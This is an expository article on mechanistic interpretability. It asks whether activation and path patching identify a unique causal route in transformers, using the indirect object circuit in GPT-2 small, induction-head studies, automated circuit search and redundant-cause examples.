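# Non-uniqueness of causal attributions in mechanistic interpretability: does path patching identify one causal route?

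## What does it mean to trace a network's output to a route through it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers change numbers inside a network while it runs, measure what happens to the output, and infer which parts of the network produced a given behaviour. They often report the result as a route, the sequence of parts through which information about the input reached the output. But the same experiments might have supported a different route equally well. This possibility matters most when many parts each contribute a little to the output, and it applies even to path patching, a technique that alters only what travels along chosen connections.

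### Components, the residual stream and paths

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a score for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then modifies the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Circuit research usually treats heads and MLPs as the components, though some researchers intervene on single neurons.

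A component does not overwrite the vector. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, L, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that the components have added:

h(L) = h(0) + [heads of layer 1 + MLP of layer 1] + … + [heads of layer L + MLP of layer L]

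A final matrix converts this sum into scores. Because every component takes its input from the stream, the output of a head in layer 3 becomes part of the input to every component in layer 4 and beyond. It also reaches the final matrix directly, without passing through any component in between.

This wiring gives the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components and the edges are the values they pass on. A path is one chain of edges from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. The number of paths is very large. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A path can pass through one head in a layer or skip them all, so there are 13 options per layer and 13¹², or about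 23 trillion, paths in total. That count ignores the MLPs and the different text positions.

In very simple transformers the paths separate cleanly. Elhage and colleagues took a model with one layer of attention and no MLPs, wrote it as a product of matrices, and multiplied out the brackets:

output matrix × (1 + head 1 + … + head n) × input matrix = direct path + path through head 1 + … + path through head n

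Each term on the right is one end-to-end path. Given the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position), the scores are the sum of these terms. In larger models, the contributions of the paths no longer simply add up, because MLPs are nonlinear and two signals that arrive together can produce an output that neither would produce alone.

### The indirect object task

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The task suits circuit research because a short algorithm solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

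The main measure of success was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

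Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why the difference between the two names' scores is a better measure than raw probability. A component that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. The difference is also nearly linear in the residual stream. A head that adds one point to it will add about one point whatever the other heads have done, whereas the same head might move the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other heads. But the difference rises equally whether the right name's score goes up or the wrong name's score goes down, so they advise checking the two scores separately.

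### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy activations between the runs. The reference input is the sentence above. The counterfactual input should differ only in the respect under study, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". A basic experiment goes as follows.

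1. Run the network on one of the two inputs and save the activations of every component.
2. Run it on the other input, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with the saved value.
3. Let all later components recompute from the altered stream, and read off the logit difference.
4. Repeat for the next component.

Noising puts counterfactual values into the reference run and looks for damage. Denoising puts reference values into the counterfactual run and looks for recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference (always Mary minus John) is +3 on the reference input and −3 on the counterfactual. Noising a certain head lowers +3 to +1.5, a quarter of the distance between the two runs. Denoising the same head raises −3 to −1. Researchers commonly express such a result as a recovered fraction, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes as

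recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (reference − counterfactual)

and clips to lie between 0 and 1. Here it comes to (−1 + 3) / (3 + 3), or one third.

The quarter and the third need not agree, because the rest of the network has different activations in the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and that neither property implies the other. They also warn that a patch can score well by damaging the model. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the model so badly that both names scored the same would give a logit difference of 0, and so a recovery of one half.

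The experiment traces only what differs between the two inputs. Both inputs are English sentences that call for a name next, so the components that handle those facts produce much the same values in both runs, and patching them changes little. Researchers can also use other replacement values, such as zero or an average over many sentences, and the choice affects the result.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

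Patching borrows its logic from causal mediation analysis, a method for asking how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. The formal definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001. In one of Pearl's examples a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin itself acts on the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, carried the scheme over to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in the place of the aspirin. For a change from reference to counterfactual input:

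- The total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes.
- The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its reference value.
- The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays as it was and only the mediator takes its counterfactual value.

Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1, a change called the total effect. They then asked how much of such a change passed through individual attention heads and neurons.

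Noising a component measures its indirect effect. In the invented example, the total effect is −6 (from +3 to −3) and the indirect effect through the head is −1.5. The denoising run measures the direct effect, because it uses the counterfactual input but holds the head at its reference value. That effect is −4 (from +3 to −1). The direct and indirect effects sum to −5.5, not −6. Pearl proved that the two add up to the total effect in linear systems, but this does not hold in general.

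Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are treated as mediators. When Wang and colleagues measure an attention head's direct effect on the output, they exclude influence that passes through other attention heads but include influence that passes through MLPs. Treating MLPs as mediators too would give a different number for the same network.

### Partial causes

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes a classic account of causation from the philosopher David Lewis, in which an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. This standard is all or nothing, and components of a language model seldom meet it. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that many components usually contribute to a behaviour and that none is decisive, so they distrust measures that record only whether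 the top answer changed. Such a measure can give all the credit to whichever component happens to push the score past the point where the top answer changes.

In a toy model, the logit difference is the sum of contributions from four heads. Head A contributes 2, B 1.5, C 1 and D −1, for a total of 3.5. (Wang and colleagues found two heads like D in GPT-2 small, which push against the correct name.) Setting the contribution of A, B, C or D to zero leaves a difference of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.5 respectively. "Mary" still has the higher logit every time, so by the all-or-nothing standard no head is a cause of the answer, although the four together account for all of it. Each head is a partial cause, meaning that it contributes to the output but doesn't determine it alone.

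### Four meanings of "unique"

To call the route behind an output unique can mean at least four things, and the toy model already separates some of them.

Tracing an output to a route could mean that only one set of components suffices for the behaviour when researchers ablate the rest, that is, replace their activations to remove their contribution. This is hardly ever true. If the behaviour is "Mary scores higher than John", then A alone suffices, and so do B alone, C alone, A with B, and all four together. Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the circuit literature claims only this kind of sufficiency, not that it has found the smallest set.

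A stricter reading requires a single minimal sufficient set, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if anything is removed. The toy model has three such sets, containing A alone, B alone and C alone. The number depends on how much of the behaviour the set must preserve. If the logit difference must stay at 3 or more, the minimal sets are A with B and A with C. At 3.2 or more, the only one is A with B. A researcher who reports "the" minimal circuit has therefore also chosen a threshold, and a slightly different threshold could have produced a different circuit.

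Uniqueness could instead mean that each component or path has one correct share of the effect. In the toy model each does, because the contributions add. The shares are 57%, 43%, 29% and −29% at every threshold, even though the network has no unique minimal set at most thresholds. Real networks are not purely additive, so their shares may not be unique.

Finally, the claim could be about the algorithm the network carries out. "Drop the name that occurs twice" and "drop the name that is the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every ordinary sentence of the indirect object task. The rules differ when an extra sentence between the trip to the store and John's gift, such as "Mary had a good day", makes both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried such texts, and GPT-2 small's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of cases to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John"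 instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length does not explain the rise. The result favours the duplicate rule, but only in part, because the model still preferred the right name about three times in four.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) frame the general problem as one of identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, under given assumptions, fix its parameters uniquely. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They hold constant both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so any two explanations that meet the standard are competing answers to the same question.

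### Why missing data is not the cause

The analogy with statistics has a limit. In medicine, causal questions often go unanswered because the necessary observation is impossible. To measure the natural direct effect of Pearl's drug, an experimenter would have to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without treatment, which can't be observed once the patient has been treated. Some effects along a particular path can't be determined from population data even when the causal diagram is fully known and has no hidden common causes.

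None of this applies to a neural network. Vig and colleagues point out that they can get the model's output for the same input under any intervention, as often as they like. Asiaee describes the network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention determine every activation and the output. The only randomness comes from sampling inputs and interventions. Averages over a few hundred sentences still have sampling error, but more runs reduce it.

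Testing every possible circuit is also impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads that one could ablate. Each set takes only moments to test, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so it may overlook circuits that would have passed.

An attribution can be non-unique even when we know every contribution exactly and test every set of heads. The four-head model has only 16 sets to test, and at a threshold of 3, both A with B and A with C qualify.

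## How does path patching test a route?

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component. If noising a head in layer 7 lowers the logit difference, the head may affect the output directly or through a head in layer 9. Path patching distinguishes these cases by sending the replacement value to some later components and the original value to the rest. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace how one attention head influences another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended it to any set of complete paths from input to output.

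### Senders, receivers and frozen heads

The original version of path patching needs a reference input, a counterfactual input, an attention head as the sender, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the final state of the residual stream or the queries, keys or values of a later head. At each position, a head compares the query with the keys of that position and earlier ones to set how much attention each gets, then copies a mixture of their values. A sender can therefore change how a later head distributes its attention (through queries or keys) or what it copies (through values), and path patching can test each separately.

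Wang and colleagues create the counterfactual input by putting three unrelated names into the sentence, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence has no single right answer. The measurement requires four runs of the network.

1. Run the counterfactual input and save the output of every head.
2. Run the reference input and save the output of every head.
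3. Run the reference input again, but give the sender its counterfactual output and freeze every other head at its reference output. Let the MLPs recompute, and save what each receiver would now take in.
4. Run the reference input once more with nothing frozen, but give the receivers the inputs saved in run 3. Let everything after them recompute, and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched network.

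The freezing in run 3 distinguishes path patching from activation patching. A sender in layer 5 could influence a receiver in layer 9 through a head in layer 7, but freezing the layer 7 head at its reference output blocks that influence. The MLPs still recompute, so what the method calls the path from sender to receiver consists of the direct connection and every route through the MLPs in between. In run 4, the receiver's altered output can also reach the scores by any route.

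### From the output back to 26 heads

Wang and colleagues started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards. They tried each head in turn as the sender, averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of inputs, and made the heads with the largest effects the receivers of the next round. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Receiver | Senders with a large effect | Apparent role |
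|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers, which lower the right name's score |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Values of those four heads | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
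| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark each token with the one that came before it |

That makes 15 heads. Wang and colleagues found three more through the keys of the heads in the third row, and another eight had a strong effect only after the researchers disabled the name movers, bringing the total to 26. When they set everything outside the circuit to average values, the mean logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept about 87% of it.

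When tracing back from the name movers, Wang and colleagues followed only the queries, not the keys or values. They reasoned that the values needed no further explanation because these heads simply copy whatever name they attend to, and that the keys at "Mary" could hold little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. These arguments are plausible, but they are not measurements, and a different judgement could have added other heads to the circuit.

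The procedure gives similar results when other researchers repeat it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, followed the same steps on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found the same kinds of heads. The main difference was a negative mover head that helped the model by lowering the score of the repeated name instead of the correct one. This head had the largest effect of any. But both searches used the same choices, so comparing them can't show what different choices would have revealed.

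### One input for each path

Testing a whole set of paths is harder, because paths share components. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their solution with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each with a connection that skips it:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

A signal can skip both layers, pass through either one, or pass through both, so the network has four paths. Replacing the output of f0 would alter both the path that goes straight from f0 to the network's output and the path that goes through f1 first.

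To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every part of the graph that has more than one consumer. The sum f0(x) + x feeds both f1 and the output, so each gets its own copy of the sum. Within each copy, x feeds both f0 and the skip connection, so each of those gets its own copy of x. The result is a tree with four inputs, one per path:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

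If all four inputs are equal, the tree computes what the original network does. Suppose a researcher suspects that f1 does not use f0's output. The path through both layers should then be unimportant. To test this, the researcher gives the counterfactual input only to that path's copy.

| Copy | Path | Input in this test |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | x → output | reference |
| x₁ | x → f0 → output | reference |
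| x₂ | x → f1 → output | reference |
| x₃ | x → f0 → f1 → output | counterfactual |

Suppose f0 triples its input, and f1 returns the amount by which its input exceeds 2, or 0 if it doesn't. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual is 0. The unpatched network gives f1(4) + 3 + 1 = 6 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual. The patched tree gives f1(0 + 1) + 3 + 1 = 4. So f1 does use the output of f0, contrary to the suspicion, and the path through both layers accounts for 2 of the 6 points. Replacing the output of f0 everywhere would have lowered the result to 1, without showing how much of the drop came through f1.

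In the patched tree, f0 passes 3 to the output and 0 to f1. No single input could put the original network in that state, because there f0 sends the same value to both. Path patching therefore measures how the network's functions would respond to a combination of signals that may never occur in normal use.

When a hypothesis implies that several paths are unimportant, path patching gives them all the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same function and a later one that averages their outputs. If the three share a counterfactual input, the average is a value that the network could produce on a real input, whereas three different inputs might give an average that the network never produces. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and sharing inputs reduces computation because the software can calculate repeated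 terms once. It also means that two paths that cancel each other out can count as unimportant together.

### Scoring a hypothesis

In this framework, a hypothesis consists of a computational graph, a set of supposedly important paths through it, a distribution of pairs of reference and counterfactual inputs, and a measure δ of the difference between two outputs. Wang and colleagues patch the path they are interested in and look for a large change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead patch every path outside the proposed set. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

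Write G_H(x_r, x_c) for the output when the important paths receive the reference input x_r and all others receive the counterfactual x_c. The score compares two averages over the pairs of inputs:

average unexplained effect = mean of δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))

average total effect = mean of δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

In the numerical example, with a single pair of inputs and the absolute difference as δ, the unexplained effect is 2 and the total effect is 6, so the hypothesis explains 67%. Treating every path as important always gives a score of 100%, and treating none as important gives 0%. A bad hypothesis can score below zero if patching some of the paths changes the output more than patching all of them.

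The average unexplained effect averages the size of the difference on each input, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is one point too high on half of the sentences and one point too low on the other half. Its average unexplained effect is 1, but its mean logit difference equals the full model's. The measure that gave the 26-head circuit 87% compares only the two means, so it would give this circuit 100%. A hypothesis can still score well on the average unexplained effect while failing badly on a few rare inputs, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum instead when rare failures matter.

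### The same test as a causal effect

The quantity behind these scores is the path-specific effect, which Pearl defined before transformers existed. It is the part of a cause's influence that travels along chosen paths. Pearl considers a system in which X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the path X → Z → W → Y, Pearl chooses which values each equation receives, because holding Z or W constant would block the effect. W responds to the new value of Z but the old value of X, and Y responds to the new value of W but the old value of Z.

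If Z is f0, W is f1 and Y is the output, this is the calculation from the example, except for the extra connection directly from the input to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out the match. The labels are reversed, because Pearl sends the new value along the paths that are unimportant under their hypothesis. Pearl's effect is also a difference from the reference outcome (4 − 6 = −2 in the example), whereas G_H is the patched output itself, 4.

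So once the graph, the inputs and the set of paths are fixed, the effect of that set has exactly one value. If path patching doesn't identify a single route, ambiguity in the effect of a path isn't the reason.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of interpretability methods, treats the version of path patching with senders and receivers as a recursive interchange intervention. An interchange intervention is an activation patch, and it is recursive here because the values patched into the last run come from a run that was itself patched. The definition includes a set of frozen variables, which may be empty, in which case everything between the sender and the receiver can respond to the patch.

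Researchers define path patching differently. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues in scoring pairs of attention heads, but its formula fixes only the sender, so it also counts influence that passes through heads in between. Barez and colleagues define path patching as replacing the value on a single edge. The measured effect of one head on another can therefore differ in size between papers, even for the same network and inputs.

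### The induction study

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried their test on induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability. The standard explanation involves two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks "athan" with the information that "N" came just before it. When "N" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the marked token, "athan", and copies it.

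The model in the study had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. Based on their attention patterns, head 0.0 appeared to be a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to be induction heads. The study used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts outside the model's training data. It measured the loss on each token, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. On the study's scale, 0% represents the claim that no path through the two induction heads matters. Testing this claim shifted the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

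The first hypothesis was the standard explanation alone. It allowed the induction heads' keys to depend only on the previous-token head, and their queries and values to depend only on the token at the relevant position, read directly. When the researchers restricted one of these three inputs at a time, the hypothesis explained 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and 53.3% for keys. When they restricted all three together, it explained only 28.2%, and they then revised it three times.

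| Hypothesis | Change | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Standard explanation only | 28.2% |
| Positional | Information about a token may also arrive through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Keys and queries may draw on a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Head 1.5 may also see which token it is about to copy | 73.5% |

The first revision came from attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attended substantially to the token at their own position, so part of their output was a transformed copy of that token, which the induction heads might have learned to read. Allowing for this raised the score for values to 86.2% and for queries to 72.6%, but barely changed the score for keys. That suggested that tokens further back also mattered, which led to the second revision. The model seemed to match sequences of several tokens instead of single ones.

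For the last revision, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mapped where patching changed the loss in particular texts. One text mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", as induction would suggest. The patched model, which was less capable of induction, did better on "Jazz". Elsewhere the patched model did worse on words that had simply appeared before. They concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which raises the probability of earlier words regardless of which words preceded them. Parroting needs information about the word itself, carried along paths that the initial hypothesis had ruled out.

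The study makes a good case that the standard explanation is incomplete, and its final hypothesis still leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained. But the researchers chose each new set of paths based on their own ideas about what was missing. They used the score to grade each set and the maps for hints about where it failed, but they never compared it with every other set of similar size.

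In the four-path network, that comparison is easy. There are only 16 possible sets, and with the same invented numbers, the best score for a set of two paths is 67%. Two sets reach it:

- x₀ and x₁ (skip both layers; pass through f0 only): f1(0) + 3 + 1 = 4
- x₁ and x₃ (pass through f0 only; pass through both layers): f1(3) + 3 + 0 = 4

f1 plays no part in the output under one set but is essential to one of the two important paths under the other. When two hypotheses have the same number of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generally prefer the one with the lower unexplained effect, but here the unexplained effect is 2 for both. A researcher who thought of only one of these sets would see a respectable score and have no sign that the other existed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether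 it is complete. For example, a set containing only a bare majority of identical voters would score perfectly.

### Searching for paths automatically

Proposing paths by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. One widely used method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery, 2023), works backwards from the output, much as Wang and colleagues did. Barez and colleagues describe it as patching each edge in turn, removing the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold, and otherwise moving on to the edges that feed it. But an edge usually belongs to many paths, so the change in output from patching it combines their effects.

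Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths instead. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change along one path and ignores everything it would have done elsewhere. At each component on the path, it computes

change in output = f(normal input + incoming change) − f(normal input)

and passes the result to the next component only. In the four-path network, replacing the input 1 with 0 is a change of −1. Along the path through both layers, f0 turns this into −3, and f1 turns the −3 into f1(4 − 3) − f1(4) = −2. The output falls from 6 to 4, the same result as with the copied tree. The method has to rerun only the components on the path, not the whole network.

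There are still far too many paths to score them all. Brunello and colleagues therefore build paths backwards from the output and extend a partial path only if its score exceeds a threshold. They assume that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two continuations have large effects in opposite directions, because the partial path can then look negligible and the search will drop both.

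On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the hand-made circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. So two methods can agree almost completely on which heads matter but disagree on how they are connected, which is a serious problem if the aim is to find a route. The 97.5% figure also doesn't measure how many other components the search picked up, and Brunello and colleagues report that the number of components, edges and paths grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

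In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a public comparison that included the method. They scored circuits by faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when counterfactual values replace everything else. They measured the gap between circuit and model at nine circuit sizes and combined the results into one number, where 0 is a perfect match. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Isolating Path Effects scored 0.02, level with the best methods, while random circuits scored 0.75. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it scored 0.57, closer to random circuits (0.72) than to the best method (0.01). Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few edges in the larger model.

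The good result does not identify a single route either. Seven other methods scored 0.02 or 0.03 on the same task and model, and the score doesn't show whether they found the same circuit. The benchmark also accepts only scores for components or edges, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by adding up the scores of its paths, and the comparison didn't test the paths themselves.

Repeated searches can agree on a circuit without showing that it is the only one. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a greedy backward search on three separately trained copies of a small transformer. Of the 18 connections that appeared in any of the three circuits, 17 appeared in all of them. The paper describes its method as "a sufficient-circuit search, not a proof of uniqueness or minimality". This caution is justified because all three circuits came from the same search method, and a search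 with different rules might have found other connections just as consistently.

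## What do patching tests show when causes are joint or redundant?

Under David Lewis's test, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. This test can miss causes when an effect has more of them than it needs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw, so the test identifies no cause.

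Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought such cases were a poor test of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Interpretability researchers can't ignore these cases so easily, because they have to decide which components to list. Mueller says overdetermination is rare in everyday life but redundancy is common in neural networks. Engineers can often remove parts of a trained model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss in performance.

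Lewis paid more attention to preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire when he sees the first shoot. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's decision to take aim, because the second would otherwise have fired. But the death does depend on the bullet in flight, because the second assassin has stood down by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis therefore counted an event as a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from it to the effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the name movers fail, are a similar case.

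### Three gates

An activation patch applies Lewis's test to a component. Suppose two components, A1 and A2, feed a third, B, which alone determines the output. A1 and A2 are both 1 in the reference run and 0 in the counterfactual run. B could combine them in at least three ways. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and an additive gate here gives half their sum. With all three gates, B is 1 in the reference run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The table gives the change in B.

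| Gate | Noising A1 or A2 alone | Noising both | Denoising A1 or A2 alone | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (joint causes) | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR (redundant causes) | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Additive | −½ | −1 | +½ | +1 |

Noising either input of the OR gate alone changes nothing, so someone who noises components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Someone who denoises one at a time would make the same mistake with the AND gate, because restoring one input changes nothing while the other is missing. Using both tests distinguishes the gates. An input that has an effect only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that has an effect only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that has an effect under both is additive. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, and also suggests forcing a component to be active on inputs where it normally isn't.

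The labels "joint" and "redundant" describe components on a particular pair of inputs, and swapping the reference and counterfactual inputs swaps the labels. If A1 and A2 were 0 in the reference run and 1 in the counterfactual, the same AND gate would show the pattern of an OR gate. Noising one input would leave B at 0, while denoising one would lower B from 1 to 0.

The gates also differ in how many minimal sets of inputs preserve or destroy the output. Either input is enough to preserve the OR gate's output, so it has two minimal sufficient sets, but only removing both inputs destroys the output. The AND gate needs both inputs, so it has one minimal sufficient set, and removing either input destroys the output.

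### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this pattern to sort the edges of real circuits. They began with a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads with constant outputs fed a function that acted as one of the gates. For the OR gate, each head output 1 and the function was 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of the two outputs. They then compared three ways of searching for circuits with noising.

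- ACDC, the greedy backward search, found one of the two OR inputs. It patched the first head, which changed nothing, and left it patched. Patching the second head then removed the gate's only remaining support, so the search kept that head. Testing them in the opposite order would have kept the other.
- EdgePruning, which learns by optimisation how much of each edge to keep, also found one OR input. Which one it found depended on the starting values.
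- Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the others stay intact, found neither.

All three methods found both inputs of the AND and additive gates. When Chen and colleagues switched to denoising, the results for AND and OR swapped.

They therefore ran each search on GPT-2 small in both directions, with the same number of edges in each circuit. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both. To check the labels on the indirect object task, they removed one or two random edges into the same component, repeated this 30 times per component, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing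 a single OR edge did little, but this was partly expected because the noising search had dropped those edges for having little effect. The comparison between removing one edge and removing two is better evidence for the labels.

Chen and colleagues also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. They compared circuits found by noising alone with those found by scoring each edge in both directions. The table shows how much scoring in both directions reduced the average difference on the indirect object task.

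| Edges in circuit | ACDC | Edge attribution patching | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The reduction is smallest for edge attribution patching. This fits the toy results because that method never chooses arbitrarily between OR inputs. The figures don't show how much disagreement remained.

The circuits found by patching in both directions were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, except with edge attribution patching, where they were clearly more faithful. Removing them damaged the model's performance more than removing the noising-only circuits did on all three tasks, which included completing a range of years and making a pronoun agree with its subject. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. Faithfulness, the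 usual score, is therefore little reason to prefer a circuit with every redundant input over one with an arbitrary selection. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their scheme, the smallest fully faithful circuit contains all the AND and ADDER edges and any one edge from each OR gate. A network with ten separate two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits.

These circuits may be more alike than their number suggests. Chen and colleagues compared their results with the 26-head circuit and found that the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one of the heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles, as when an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Two circuits that differ only in their OR edges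 could therefore list different heads but describe the same steps.

However, how edges are sorted depends on the method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning produced mostly ADDER edges. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and be mislabelled. Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits the same size because their tests showed acceptable levels of mislabelling at equal sizes, but some labels may still be wrong.

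It is also unclear how much of a large model's behaviour depends on OR gates. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect would usually add up, so each would have a measurable effect of its own. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did. But Mueller also warns against accepting a few missed components to keep the search practical. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds.

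### Eleven voters

Testing in both directions can still miss every cause. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Suppose there are 11 voters, all of which vote yes on the reference input and no on the counterfactual. Noising one voter leaves a majority of 10 to 1 for yes. Denoising one leaves a majority of 10 to 1 for no. Patching any single voter therefore has no effect in either direction, although the voters together completely determine the output.

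Path patching tests sets of paths, so it can do better. Treat the path through each voter as one unit, give some of these paths the reference input, and give the rest the counterfactual. The output stays at yes if at least six paths receive the reference input. Any six voters therefore have an average unexplained effect of zero, and so explain 100% of the behaviour. Any five explain 0%, because the other six outvote them. The number of minimal sufficient sets is the number of ways to choose six voters from 11:

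11! / (6! × 5!) = 462

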